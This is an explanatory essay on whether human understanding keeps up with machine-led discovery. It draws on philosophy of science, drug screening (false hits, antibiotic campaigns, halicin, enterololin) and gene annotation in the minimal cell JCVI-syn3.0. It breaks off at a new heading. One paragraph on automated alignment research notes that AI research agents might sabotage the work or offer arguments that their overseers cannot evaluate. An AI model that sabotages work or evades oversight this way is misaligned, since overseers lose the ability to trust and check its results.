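# Does Human Understanding Keep Pace When Machines Do Most of the Discovery?

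## Discovery, confirmation and understanding: the terms of the question

Machines now do much of the work of scientific discovery. Robots test chemical compounds for useful activity, sequencers read genomes, telescopes automatically report changes in the sky, and artificial intelligence (AI) programs write mathematical proofs. In several of these fields, output has grown faster than people can check or explain it. Evans and Duede, in *After science* (2025), call the general trend "a curious inversion" in which human control of nature has begun to outpace human understanding of it, and in some instances seems possible with no understanding at all.

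Whether understanding can keep pace, and the consequences when it does not, matter most to people who must rely on results they did not produce, which is nearly everyone most of the time. A doctor prescribes drugs that other people tested, and a mathematician cites theorems whose proofs she has never read. For both, it is usually enough to know that someone competent has checked the result. Problems arise when nobody has checked it, or when someone has confirmed that it works but nobody knows when it would fail.

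### Four stages

A result is anything that a discovery process presents as a finding, such as an active compound, a gene, a material or a proof. The first stage is producing the result. The second, confirmation, establishes that it is correct, whether or not anyone knows why it holds. The third, explanation, shows why it holds, in a form that lets a person predict related cases and notice when the result would fail. The last stage is absorption into common knowledge, when people other than the discoverers can use the explanation, teach it and argue with it. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, consider it enough that the members of a scientific community can collectively explain, defend and contest a finding, and can pass that ability on to newcomers.

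Metformin, a common diabetes drug, shows how far apart the stages can be. *The Legibility Problem* (Carter, 2026) traces it from herbal medicine through chemical purification to animal studies and clinical trials. Chemists had the compound before trials showed that it helped patients, so production came before confirmation. Millions of people have taken it over more than 70 years, but researchers still do not fully understand how it acts in the body, so confirmation is ahead of explanation. Explanation is in turn ahead of absorption, because most people who take metformin, and probably some who prescribe it, do not know what specialists have learned about its mechanism. These gaps are not treated as a reason for patients to stop taking it.

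A backlog can build up at any of these points, and the remedy depends on which. Unconfirmed results need more tests because some may be false. Results that people have confirmed but not explained are safe to use under the conditions tested, but someone still has to work out why they hold, and more tests of the same kind may not help with that.

### What it takes to understand something

Many philosophers of the early twentieth century set understanding aside as a matter of psychology. De Regt and Dieks (2003), in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, brought it back with a general criterion for when a theory is intelligible, and Henk de Regt developed the idea in his 2017 book, *Understanding Scientific Understanding*. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a theory is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can recognize its characteristic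 consequences in qualitative terms, "without performing exact calculations". Scientists understand a phenomenon when they have an explanation of it that is based on an intelligible theory, fits the evidence and is internally consistent.

Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, for example, described the nerve impulse in equations with four variables. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* recounts how these equations both predicted the shape of the electrical spike and explained it as the interplay of sodium flowing quickly into the cell and potassium flowing slowly out. Someone who understands this mechanism, unlike someone who has only a table of recorded spikes, can tell without solving the equations that a slower outflow of potassium should make the spike last longer.

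De Regt offers the test as a sufficient condition, which leaves room for other ways of understanding. Whether a theory is intelligible also depends on the skills of the scientists who use it. De Regt and Dieks stress that this can change over time, so a claim that nobody understands a theory applies only to the time when it is made. A harder problem, which the reviewer raises, is that a just-so story made up after the fact might pass the test because it is neat, easy to reason with and contradicts nothing. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, warn that AI tools can make this problem worse and leave scientists believing that they understand more than they do. This is a reason to ask whether an explanation has predicted something new, and to give little weight to how satisfying it feels.

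In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, the philosopher Paul Humphreys (2009) called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly the steps that bear on whether the output deserves belief. The process is *essentially* opaque if the person, given the kind of creature they are, could never know them all. A short program that nobody has read yet is opaque only in the weaker sense, since reading it may be enough to learn those elements. A large simulation is essentially opaque because it runs too many calculations too fast for any person or group to follow. Beisbart later proposed treating opacity as a matter of degree, based on how hard it is for humans to know and understand why a method's outcomes arise.

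Humphreys extended the worry to neural networks, the programs behind most current AI. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, explains why these networks are hard to interpret. In an ordinary scientific model, most variables stand for something in the world. In a deep network, many nodes together represent one feature, each node helps represent many features, and the features may not match any concept scientists have.

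Whether a discovery process is opaque and whether people can understand its results are separate questions. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, describe how Mario Krenn, a physicist, and two colleagues had an AI system design gravitational-wave detectors, which register tiny ripples in space-time. It found more than a dozen designs that are, at least in theory, more sensitive than any that people had devised. Anyone with the right training can inspect a whole design and compute how it performs, by hand or with standard software, yet after half a year of analysis the physicists could not say why the designs worked. Other programs from Krenn's group have found quantum optics experiments whose underlying idea the physicists did grasp, in some cases within weeks, even if no one could have followed much of the search that led to them.

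### Is reliable prediction enough?

Philosophers and scientists disagree about whether any of this should hold up the use of a result. Some ask only for reliability. In *Of opaque oracles* (2025), Ortmann argues that scientists may rely on AlphaFold2, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, if trustworthy researchers have tested it and compellingly established its reliability for the context in question, even if nobody understands what the network learned in training. Ratti adds that whether opacity is a problem depends on the goal. A network that sorts tumours into molecular types is useless for explaining how cancer develops, but biologists can check its sorting against clinical and laboratory measurements, so its opacity does no harm when sorting is the goal. Working physicists often share this attitude. David Sutherland, a theorist at the University of Glasgow,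 told Malone in *AI's black box problem* (2026) that he would rank reproducibility above interpretability.

This position is persuasive because waiting for an explanation can deprive people of useful treatments. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a complete account of how it works, and they still use lithium that way. Patients would have had neither if doctors had needed to explain them first. A good trial also measures the outcome that people care about, whereas an appealing mechanism can turn out to be wrong. Some empiricist philosophers go further and hold that explanations have scientific value only as a means to better predictions.

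The best argument for understanding is that the same tests have limited reach, because a track record covers only the conditions in which it was kept. Ratti describes networks that learn to classify medical images as cancer or not cancer from non-medical information that happens to be in the image. Such a network can score very well, and its score gives no sign that it will fail in a hospital whose images lack that information. Heidari and Mohseni assume for the sake of argument that AI is more accurate than human researchers, but point out that this would not guarantee accuracy in new domains. They argue that understanding is what lets a community anticipate, diagnose and correct failures, including those of the systems it relies on. For a thousand years, astronomers predicted the positions of the planets with epicycles, circles that ride on other circles. The scheme worked, but each planet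 needed its own fitted set, so astronomers could use it to predict little about a body that nobody had yet tracked.

Koskinen (2023) raises a different objection in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*. Scientists depend on colleagues whose work they cannot check, and this is tolerable because they trust people who can answer for what they did. When a system is essentially opaque, nobody can answer for all of its work. Ortmann replies that somebody can still answer for the testing. That seems right, but it makes trust in the system depend entirely on the tests.

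So the dispute depends largely on how closely the conditions of use resemble the conditions of testing. Heidari and Mohseni, like Krenn and Champion, imagine an oracle that is always correct and never gives reasons, and all four think scientists would still want more from it. They may be right, but people who depend on other people's results have no guarantee of correctness, and for them the practical argument matters more than the intrinsic worth of understanding. Reliability is enough where failures show up soon, happen often enough to be counted and do little harm, but it is a much weaker assurance where a failure would be rare, late or irreversible. In *Automating the practice of science* (2025), Musslick, Bartlett and colleagues instead draw the line by field, giving more weight to understanding in basic science and to prediction and control in applied science. That division seems too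 coarse, because medicine is an applied science and an ordinary trial can miss a rare side effect.

### The arithmetic of a backlog

Suppose a field produces 100 confirmed results in its first year and its output doubles every year, while people in the field can explain 100 results a year. In the year *t* years after the first, the field produces 100 × 2^*t* results, and people can explain 1 / 2^*t* of them.

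| Years after the start | Results that year | Explained that year | Share explained | Total unexplained so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% | 0 |
| 1 | 200 | 100 | 50% | 100 |
| 2 | 400 | 100 | 25% | 400 |
| 3 | 800 | 100 | 12.5% | 1,100 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 100 | 6.3% | 2,600 |
| 5 | 3,200 | 100 | 3.1% | 5,700 |

After five years, the field explains about 3% of what it produces. If production stopped then, its people would need 57 years to work through the backlog. Having twice as many explainers from the start would raise the five-year share to 6.3%, delaying the decline by only one year. If explaining capacity instead grew 20% a year, the share after five years would be about 8%. Heidari and Mohseni give no numbers but state the general point that if AI output grows faster than the human capacity to absorb it, the understood share of confirmed findings will fall.

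The sum is correct but can still mislead badly, mainly because it assumes that each result needs its own explanation. In science at its best, one theory may explain thousands of results. Krenn's group built an algorithm, Theseus, that presents its solutions to problems in quantum optics as simplified graphs, so that a physicist can see the idea behind them. One solution was a way of generating entanglement (a quantum link between particles). The group recognized the structure that made it work and extended it to a family of more complex cases. In the table, 100 explanations a year would cover all of the fifth year's output if each accounted for 32 results. Whether a field can expect that depends on whether its results have common causes, and there is no reason to think all fields are alike in this.

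Results also differ in importance, and most may never need an explanation. Heidari and Mohseni would prioritize explaining results whose failure would be damaging or hard to reverse, results on which many other findings depend, and results that bear on what research people should pursue. A field that explained the right 3% of its results might be doing well. But someone has to identify those results, and it can take a fair amount of understanding to recognize which ones are dangerous.

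The rate of 100 a year is also chosen for convenience. It could rise if developers build AI systems that teach people what other AI systems have found, as Krenn and Champion hope. It could fall if young researchers no longer learn to do the work themselves.

### Alignment research and the cases

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Its results include training methods, tests for bad behaviour and arguments that a given system is safe enough to release.

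AI agents have begun to do some of this research, as in *Automated alignment researchers* (2026) from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The people who oversee these agents must judge results they did not produce, with less evidence than a doctor has in a trial report. Anthropic concedes in *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* (2026) that measuring the success of alignment research is "enormously challenging". Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that much of the work consists of fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria of success and on which people make systematic errors of judgement. Errors could then go unnoticed in an overall verdict that a system is safe, even if no agent intends sabotage, and some of the agents' solutions may rest on arguments that humans cannot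 evaluate. A track record gives only limited reassurance, because each new system differs from the last and a serious failure might not allow a second try.

Six older fields have worked with machine output for longer, and they give some idea of what to expect, partly because the delay comes at a different stage in each. Drug screening and genome sequencing have the longest records. Robots find active compounds far faster than chemists learn how those compounds act, and biologists have waited decades to learn what some genes do. In survey astronomy the delay is in confirmation, because telescopes report millions of detections a night and astronomers can follow up only a few. The A-Lab, a robot chemistry laboratory, set off a dispute about what it had made. Go and chess are at the other extreme, because winning a game settles who played better and the only remaining question is what people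 learned from the winner. Mathematics has recently come close to this. A program can now check every step of a formal proof before the mathematical community has begun to explain, simplify and absorb it, a process the mathematician Terence Tao calls digestion.

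## High-throughput drug screening: many active compounds, few known mechanisms

Drug companies were among the first to automate discovery on a large scale. In high-throughput screening, which became common in the early 1990s, robots test hundreds of thousands of compounds, and sometimes more than a million, for a useful effect such as killing a bacterium. The testing may take only weeks, but it can take years to find out which compounds really have the effect and how they work.

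### How a screen works

A screen starts with a compound library, a stock of chemicals that a company or university has bought or made. Robots put a small amount of each compound into its own well on a plastic plate, often one with 384 wells, together with the protein or living cells the compound is supposed to affect. An assay, or test, then measures the effect, often as a change in light. The researchers set a threshold, and any compound that passes it is a hit. They retest the hits, usually at several concentrations, and run secondary assays, which measure the effect by a different method or check for problems such as damage to human cells. A hit that chemists think they can improve into a drug becomes a lead. At some point, researchers also look for the mechanism of action, the molecular events that produce the compound's effect.

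*The repurposing of Tebipenem pivoxil as alternative therapy for severe gastrointestinal infections* describes a screen of about 1.7 million compounds from the drug company GlaxoSmithKline against *Shigella*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea. The researchers tested every compound at one concentration on a laboratory strain, then retested the hits. They kept those that halved the strain's growth at less than a tenth of that concentration and tried them on two strains from patients in Vietnam. After four of the six stages, 2,269 compounds in seven classes remained. The researchers proposed tebipenem pivoxil, an existing antibiotic, as a treatment.

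This was a phenotypic screen: the researchers looked for an effect (the bacteria stop growing) and left its cause for later. In a target-based screen, researchers first choose a protein they believe matters in the disease, then look for compounds that act on it. This gives them a proposed mechanism from the start, but they still have to show that the compound works that way in a living cell. The TB Alliance's *Whole Cell Hit-to-Lead Program* uses phenotypic screening to find tuberculosis drugs. Its chemists improve a compound by measuring how little of it stops the bacteria growing, and the search for its target usually begins once the compound looks promising.

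### Why most hits are false

Suppose a library contains 1,000,000 compounds and 0.1% of them, or 1,000, are truly active. An assay with 90% sensitivity detects 900 of these. If it also has a false-positive rate of 1%, it wrongly flags 9,990 of the 999,000 inactive compounds. The share of hits that are real is then

900 / (900 + 9,990) ≈ 8%.

The assay classifies about 99% of compounds correctly, but any given hit is probably false because inactive compounds far outnumber active ones. Detecting all 1,000 active compounds would hardly help, since only 9% of hits would be real. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% instead would raise that share to 47%.

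Retesting is the obvious remedy for false hits, but how much it helps depends on why they occurred. The table is based on the assumption that the second test has the same error rates as the first and misses a different 10% of the active compounds.

| Stage | True hits | False hits | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| Retest, if every false hit was a random error | 810 | 100 | 89% |
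| Retest, if half the false hits recur every time | 810 | 5,045 | 14% |

Repeating an assay can catch random errors, such as a robot dispensing too much liquid into one well, because the same error is unlikely to affect the same compound again. But some compounds give a false reading every time they are tested, so repeating the assay only makes researchers more confident in the false result.

Baell and Holloway (2010), in *New Substructure Filters for Removal of Pan Assay Interference Compounds (PAINS)*, measured how common such compounds were in the library of their institute in Melbourne. They compared six screens of 93,212 compounds. Each screen tested whether the compounds stopped a pair of proteins from binding. Most of the compounds, 73,164, were not hits in any screen. But 2,062 were hits in four or more, including 362 in all six, which is implausible if each compound acts on one particular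 protein.

The assay these screens used shows how this can happen. It attaches each of the two proteins to a different kind of tiny bead. When the proteins bind, the beads come close together, and light shone on one bead releases a reactive form of oxygen that makes the other glow. A compound that keeps the proteins apart dims the glow, but so does a blue or green dye that absorbs the light, or a chemical that removes the oxygen. Other compounds react with proteins in general, stick to them in many places or form clumps. Baell and Holloway concluded that colour explained few of their cases and that reaction with proteins was probably the main cause. That would be more worrying, because nearly all biological assays contain proteins.

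They turned their results into 480 chemical patterns that flag suspicious compounds, and tried these on a new screen that used a different detection technology. The screen produced 941 hits from the original library, of which 198 passed a retest and 50 then passed a secondary assay of another type. The patterns flagged 40 of those 50 compounds as suspicious, even though all 50 had passed three rounds of testing.

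A match is a reason to do more tests before spending money on chemistry, but it does not prove that a compound is useless. The same patterns flag about 5% of drugs already on the market, and the institute's own chemists had turned one frequent hitter into a potent compound against a specific target.

The institute set up its library in 2003, so it had worked with these compounds for about six years before it had a systematic way to remove them. During those years, its chemists made variants of several and saw early signs that changes in structure produced sensible changes in activity, but the pattern did not hold. Baell and Holloway found other laboratories' papers reporting the same chemical families as hits against many unrelated proteins and as promising starting points for drugs. They suspected that academic groups, many of them new to screening and under pressure to publish, lacked the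 drug companies' experience in removing such compounds. In 2014, Baell and the chemist Michael Walters were still warning in *Nature* that these compounds were polluting the literature. A false hit of this kind often comes with a false explanation, because the claim that a compound blocks a certain protein is also a claim about how it works.

### GlaxoSmithKline's search for antibiotics

Choosing a drug's target before screening should leave less to explain afterward. The first complete bacterial genome, published in 1995, gave drug companies hundreds of targets to choose from. *Drugs for bad bugs* (Payne, Gwynn and colleagues, 2007) reports that over seven years GlaxoSmithKline evaluated more than 300 genes and ran 70 high-throughput screening campaigns. According to *Challenges in Screening* (2014), the National Research Council's summary of a workshop on antibiotics, the company looked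 for genes that many bacteria share and need to survive, and that have no close human equivalent. A drug against such a gene's protein should kill many kinds of bacteria without harming the patient.

The 70 campaigns produced 16 hits that were confirmed in follow-up, and five leads. Chemists optimized two of the leads, but neither reached human trials. Slides from the Foundation for Science and Technology (2014) put the success rate for finding leads at 7%, and give a similar figure for Pfizer, which found four leads in 62 screens. The industry average across all diseases was 80%. Antibiotics are an unusually hard case, so their record is a poor guide to screening for other drugs, such as cancer drugs.

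The screens had enough targets but failed for several other reasons. Süssmuth, Kulike‐Koczula and colleagues (2025) report in *Fighting Antimicrobial Resistance* that GlaxoSmithKline, and later AstraZeneca in 65 campaigns of its own, could find compounds that bound tightly to the chosen protein. In whole bacteria, however, these compounds often failed to cross the cell's membranes, or the cell pumped them out again. *Antibacterial Discovery*, a review of the field, also attributes the failures to the libraries, which chemists had filled with small, simple molecules that bore little resemblance to known antibiotics. Pompliano (2007), who had helped write the GlaxoSmithKline paper, gave *Antibacterial discovery* a subtitle that sums up the lesson he drew, "It's not about the target".

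Even when a compound killed bacteria, it did not always do so by acting on its intended target. Karen Shaw, then at Cubist Pharmaceuticals, told the National Research Council workshop that activity against an enzyme and activity against the bacterium were often unrelated. Chemists could spend months making a compound better at killing bacteria and then find that they had been making it more generally toxic. A target-based screen gives researchers a hypothesis about the mechanism, and Shaw urged them to keep testing it throughout the project.

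Later groups have tried to choose their compounds better. In 2024, the non-profit partnership GARDP reported screening 48,015 compounds against live cultures of two highly resistant bacteria. It had selected most of the compounds using rules about which molecules can get into this kind of cell. The screen produced two confirmed hits and no leads (Bradford, 2024, *48,015 → 0*).

### Where new drugs came from

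Screening was meant to produce medicines mostly for other diseases, and its record there is better, although people disagree about which kind of screen deserves the credit. The drug researcher David Swinney helped to count the first-in-class drugs (those that act on a target or pathway no earlier drug had used) that US regulators approved between 1999 and 2008. In that count, phenotypic screening had produced more small-molecule drugs than target-based work had, although companies had put most of their money into target-based work. Eder, Sedrani and Wiesmann (2014), in *The discovery of first-in-class drugs*, extended the period to 2013 and came to nearly the opposite conclusion.

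| How the drug was found | Earlier count, 1999–2008 | Eder and colleagues, 1999–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Small molecule, target chosen first | 17 | 45 |
| Biologic (an antibody or other protein) | 25 | 33, plus one under phenotypic screening |
| Phenotypic screening | 28 | 8 |
| Work on a compound with known effects | Part of phenotypic screening | 25 |
| Other | 5 | 2 |
| Total | 75 | 113 |

Much of the disagreement is about definitions. The earlier count used "phenotypic screening" for almost any discovery made without a target. Eder and colleagues, who worked at the drug company Novartis, kept the term for tests of large numbers of compounds and put drugs that began with a plant extract or an older chemical in a separate group. They also counted biologics as target-based, and their study covered five more years, which added many target-based approvals. By their count, high-throughput screens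 against a target made a useful but limited contribution, supplying the starting point for 18 of the 113 first-in-class drugs.

Neither count can show which method works better, because both start from approved drugs and leave out the failures. A method that produced 45 drugs from 10,000 attempts would look better than one that produced eight from 100. In *How medicines were discovered*, Swinney (2025) still holds his general view that researchers find first-in-class medicines "without a blueprint" and need luck and trial and error as well as knowledge.

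### Falling output per dollar

In 2012, the analyst Jack Scannell and three colleagues reported that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called the trend Eroom's law, spelling "Moore" backwards to contrast it with Moore's law, the long-running growth in computer power. The decline began about 40 years before high-throughput screening became common, so screening can be blamed at most for failing to reverse it.

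Scannell and his colleagues proposed four main causes of the fall. A new drug has to improve on all the good, cheap ones that already exist. Regulators have become more cautious with each safety scandal. Companies spent too freely when sales were strong. The industry also put too much faith in basic research and brute-force screening, and too little in older methods that tested fewer compounds in living animals and people. Only the last cause concerns screening, and the data do not show how much of the fall each one explains. Clinical trials account for a large part of the spending, so testing compounds faster will save little unless better ones reach trials as a result.

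Eder and colleagues argued instead that the pessimists were judging too soon. The median drug in their sample was approved 22 years after the first publication of the underlying idea, target or type of compound. The main tools of target-based discovery matured between about 1985 and 2000, so many of the resulting drugs would have been due only after 2010. Later figures give this argument some support. In 2020, a group that included Scannell reported that approvals per dollar had stopped falling around 2010 and begun to rise. It partly credited better information about which targets matter in human disease. However, approvals are a crude measure, because a drug for a very rare disease counts as much as one for heart failure. The recovery might also be partly due to companies choosing drugs that are easier to get approved.

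### How researchers find a mechanism

For antibiotics, an early step is to add the compound to bacteria and measure whether they still make DNA, RNA, protein and cell wall. If all four stop at once, the compound is probably a general poison, and if only one stops, the target probably lies in that pathway. Shaw told the National Research Council that her team used this test in screening 22,000 samples from marine organisms. About 7% of the samples, or some 1,500, had antibacterial activity. The test ruled out 80% of those as nonspecific, and further quick checks ruled out about half of the rest. Chemists still had to isolate the active molecule and work out its structure for the remaining 150 or so, and very few were worth developing.

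Some compounds killed bacteria without stopping production of any of the four. Shaw's team found that these compounds often led to new targets, though an automatic filter might throw them out as uninformative.

To get from a pathway to a particular protein, researchers often grow bacteria in low doses of the compound until some become resistant, then sequence the resistant bacteria's genomes. Repeated mutations in one gene suggest that its protein is the target, although the protein may instead be part of a pump that removes the drug. Researchers can also make bacteria produce less of one protein at a time, because a cell short of the compound's target should be unusually sensitive to the compound. One tuberculosis team used this idea in the initial screen, testing compounds on pools of strains that were each short of one essential protein. The strains covered 474 essential genes, and the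 method found more than ten times as many hits as a screen of ordinary bacteria, each with a clue to its mechanism. Finally, researchers purify the suspected target and show that the compound binds to it and stops it working.

Finding out how an active compound works can take years, even for a well-funded company. Zosurabalpin, an experimental antibiotic against the hospital bacterium *Acinetobacter baumannii*, came from a compound library that, according to Drug Discovery News' *The search for new antibiotics goes macrocyclic*, Roche had acquired about ten years earlier. Roche had genetic evidence that the compound blocks the machinery that carries a fatty molecule to the cell's outer surface. Harvard University's *New research* reports that the company approached a Harvard laboratory in late 2020 to confirm this. The two teams published the mechanism in early 2024. Roche had started developing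 the drug before it had a full account of how it worked. Similarly, the makers of bedaquiline, a tuberculosis drug approved in 2012, found it by testing compounds on whole bacteria and only afterwards identified the enzyme it blocks.

### Halicin and enterololin

Machine learning has changed the start of this process more than the end. To find halicin, announced in 2020, Jonathan Stokes and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) trained a neural network on 2,335 molecules, of which 120 had stopped the bacterium *E. coli* from growing. According to Süssmuth and colleagues, Stokes's team then ran the model on about 6,100 molecules that other groups had already developed as drugs or possible drugs. They tested 99 of its choices, and 51 stopped *E. coli* from growing. That success rate of 52%, against 5% in the training set, saves a lot of laboratory work. *Use of Artificial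 Intelligence and Machine Learning for Discovery of Drugs* reports that the team also ran the model on 107 million other compounds and found eight more with antibacterial activity.

The network had learned which structures tend to stop growth, but its predictions did not explain how halicin did so, and the researchers had to find that out through conventional experiments. They first tried to breed resistant *E. coli*, whose mutations might have pointed to the mechanism, but no resistance appeared in 30 days. Changes in the bacterium's gene activity then suggested that halicin disrupts the difference in acidity across the cell membrane, which the cell uses as an energy source, and direct measurements supported this. The researchers published the explanation in the same paper as the discovery.

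So in this case explanation kept pace with discovery, and the problem was halicin's suitability as a drug. It cured infected wounds in mice, but Bradford points out that it lacks other properties that a drug needs. *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of Antibiotics*, a 2026 review, lists it among candidates that it calls "clinically and biologically confirmed". The mouse results support "biologically", but they are not clinical evidence.

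Enterololin, which Stokes's group (by then at McMaster University in Canada) reported in 2025, is more relevant to the question of understanding because AI also helped to find its mechanism. The group wanted to treat people with inflammatory bowel disease using a drug that would kill a harmful type of *E. coli* but spare most other gut bacteria. According to *Leveraging the lipoprotein trafficking pathway for the development of novel antimicrobials*, the researchers screened about 11,000 molecules against this bacterium, then narrowed the field by molecular weight, structure and other properties. They next used DiffDock, a program from MIT that predicts how a molecule will fit into a protein. It predicted that enterololin binds to LolCDE, a group of proteins that helps to move fatty proteins towards the cell's outer membrane.

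Such a prediction is only a hypothesis, so the group tested it. They bred resistant bacteria and found mutations in the predicted place. They also measured gene activity and reduced the supply of the target proteins, and those results agreed with the prediction. According to Stokes, the work took about six months, while similar studies can take up to two years.

The saving is real if that estimate holds for other compounds, but this case was favourable. Stokes's group had already linked an earlier AI-found antibiotic, abaucin, to the same transport system, and according to the review of that work, the group was looking for more compounds that act there. Someone who expects a certain answer can check it faster than someone with no idea where to look. AI shortened the search for a hypothesis worth testing, but researchers still had to do the laboratory work that turned the prediction into an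 explanation, and that work would have taken longer if the prediction had been wrong.

### Drugs that nobody could explain

Doctors have used many treatments besides metformin, lithium and general anaesthetics without fully knowing how they work. Researchers discovered the first major generation of antibiotics by watching whether bacteria grew, and *Brief Overview of Approaches and Challenges in New Antibiotic Development* notes that the mechanisms were often identified many years after approval. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but pharmacologists did not work out its main action until 1971. Of the 33 drugs that Eder and colleagues traced to discovery without a target, nine still had an unclear or unknown mechanism in 2014.

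Besides helping patients, an unexplained drug can help researchers discover how it works. Sirolimus, which doctors use to prevent rejection of transplanted organs, began as an antifungal compound. Biologists studying how it worked found mTOR, a protein that controls cell growth and is now a target for other drugs. The cholesterol drug ezetimibe came from a project aimed at one enzyme, but researchers noticed that it worked in animals for some other reason. They kept developing it, and US regulators approved it in 2002, two years before anyone identified the protein it blocks.

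The harm from not knowing a drug's mechanism is harder to measure, because that ignorance usually goes together with poor testing. In the best-known example, a German company began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and doctors also gave it to pregnant women for nausea. By the time it left most markets in 1961 and 1962, it had caused severe birth defects in some 10,000 children. Researchers did not find the protein it binds to until 2010, but preventing the disaster did not require that knowledge. The company had not properly tested the drug's effects in pregnancy, and doctors identified the danger by noticing unusual numbers of babies with the same malformations.

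Even so, better tests might have failed without some knowledge of the mechanism. Thalidomide does little harm to the embryos of rats and mice, the animals a laboratory would most likely have used, but causes defects in rabbits much as it does in people. Later work on the mechanism traced part of this difference to small variations between species in the proteins involved. A researcher who knew this in 1957 would have known which animals could make the drug look safer than it was. But doctors brought thalidomide back before 2010 to treat leprosy complications and a blood cancer, under strict rules to prevent pregnancy. They relied on trials and a clear idea of when the drug is dangerous.

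Knowing the intended mechanism does not make a drug safe either. Pfizer designed torcetrapib to block a protein called CETP and so raise "good" cholesterol, and it did. In a trial of about 15,000 people, 82 of those who took it died, against 51 in the comparison group, and Pfizer stopped the trial in December 2006. The drug also raised blood pressure, through an effect unrelated to CETP.

In both cases people discovered the harm by counting what happened to patients. Medicine can tolerate a long backlog of drugs that are known to work but not understood, largely because it can track patients' outcomes. A company can test a compound on a few dozen volunteers, then hundreds of patients, then thousands, and doctors can stop prescribing it when something goes wrong. These checks give the least protection to people left out of trials, as pregnant women were in the 1950s, and against harms that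 take decades to appear.

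## Genome sequencing: genes found decades before their functions

A drug screen shows what an active compound does to a cell, but genome sequencing often gives biologists a gene with no sign of what it does. Machines now read a new bacterial genome in hours, while finding out what a single gene does can still take years. Most of what databases record about gene function therefore comes from software. Estimates of the share of proteins with any link to experimental data in UniProt, the most widely used database of protein functions, range from under 0.5% to 15%, according to *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions* (de Crécy-Lagard, Dias and colleagues, 2025).

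### How software labels a gene

A sequencing machine reads DNA in fragments, and software joins these into a genome, a long string written in four chemical letters. To find genes in bacterial DNA, another program looks for long stretches between a "start" signal and a "stop" signal, because such stretches seldom occur by chance. It then translates each stretch into the protein, a chain of amino acids, that a cell would build from it. The genes of animals and plants come in pieces, which makes them harder to find. *Chimeric mis-annotations of genes remain pervasive in eukaryotic non-model organisms* (2025) reports that programs still wrongly merge separate genes into one.

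The next step is annotation, which assigns a function to each gene. A program compares the gene's protein with those in databases, and if it finds a close enough match, it copies the function listed for that match. This often works, because similar proteins usually descend from a common ancestor and many still do the same job. But cells sometimes duplicate a gene, and the spare copy can evolve a new function after only a few changes to the amino acids in its protein.

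The *E. coli* protein YciO shows that resemblance can be a misleading guide to a protein's function. YciO looks like TsaC, an enzyme that helps modify some of the RNA molecules cells use to build proteins, and has most of the amino acids TsaC uses for its chemistry. In a test tube, YciO carries out the same reaction, but about 20,000 times more slowly. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues point out that it does not do TsaC's job in living bacteria, and nobody yet knows what it does instead.

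A label copied by similarity is therefore unconfirmed. To confirm it, biologists have to do experiments, such as deleting the gene to see what the cell can no longer do or purifying the protein and measuring its activity, and they may need both, as with YciO.

### The minimal cell

In 2016, Clyde Hutchison and colleagues, most of them at the J. Craig Venter Institute, announced JCVI-syn3.0, a living bacterium with as few genes as they could give it. They hoped such a simple cell would help biologists understand everything a cell needs to live.

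*Essential metabolism for a minimal cell* (Breuer, Earnest and colleagues, 2019), co-written by several members of the original team, describes how that team built the cell. The researchers began with *Mycoplasma mycoides*, a parasite of goats and cattle with an already small genome. They made a copy of its DNA from chemicals and put the copy into a cell of a related species, which it took over. To find out which genes the cell could live without, they used transposons, pieces of DNA that insert themselves at random and usually disable any gene they land in. If almost no surviving cells had an insertion in a certain gene, the team called that gene essential. If cells with an insertion survived at first but others outgrew them over several generations, the team called the gene quasi-essential.

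The team could not simply delete everything else, because two genes may do the same job and the cell may need one of them. The team arrived at JCVI-syn3.0 after three rounds of designing, building and testing. The cell has 473 genes, 438 of which code for proteins, and its genome is smaller than that of any independently reproducing cell found in nature. It divides every two to three hours in a rich broth, while the version with the full genome divides about every hour.

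The team had shown that the cell needs nearly all of its 473 genes to grow well, but could not assign a specific function to 149 of them, or about 31%. *Environmental conditions shape the nature of a minimal bacterial genome*, a 2019 study, divides the 149 into groups of 84 and 65. The team had a general idea of what the 84 do, such as that the protein binds DNA or sits in the cell's membrane, but no idea what the 65 do.

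Biologists have since narrowed the gap, mostly by inference. Within months, in *Unknown unknowns*, Danchin and Fang (2016) proposed functions for some of the genes by reasoning as an engineer would about what a cell has to do. Breuer and colleagues built a 338-reaction model of a sister strain's metabolism and looked for reactions that the cell must carry out but that no known gene explained. Others suggested that some of the proteins clean up toxic by-products or remove damaged molecules.

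The latest count comes from Mushegian, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0*. They took the proteins whose 2016 labels were uninformative and removed those for which Danchin and Fang had proposed a function, which left 56. The comparable original figure is 65, not 149, which also includes genes with a general label. Using larger databases and better search programs, Mushegian and colleagues found informative similarities for 16 of the 56. About 40 therefore remain completely unexplained, ten years after the cell was built.

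The 16 new labels are untested predictions, and some explain little. At least six of the proteins resemble a known enzyme but lack amino acids that the enzyme needs to work. For example, one essential gene codes for a protein that resembles a bacterial toxin, but all four of the amino acids that make the toxin active are different. It is hard to see why a cell living alone in a rich broth would need a toxin, especially an inactive one. Some genes may seem essential only because a transposon that lands in them also disrupts a neighbouring gene, but Mushegian and colleagues think this cannot explain the toxin-like gene. Biologists have probably learned what its protein evolved from, but they still don't know what it does.

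### The unknome

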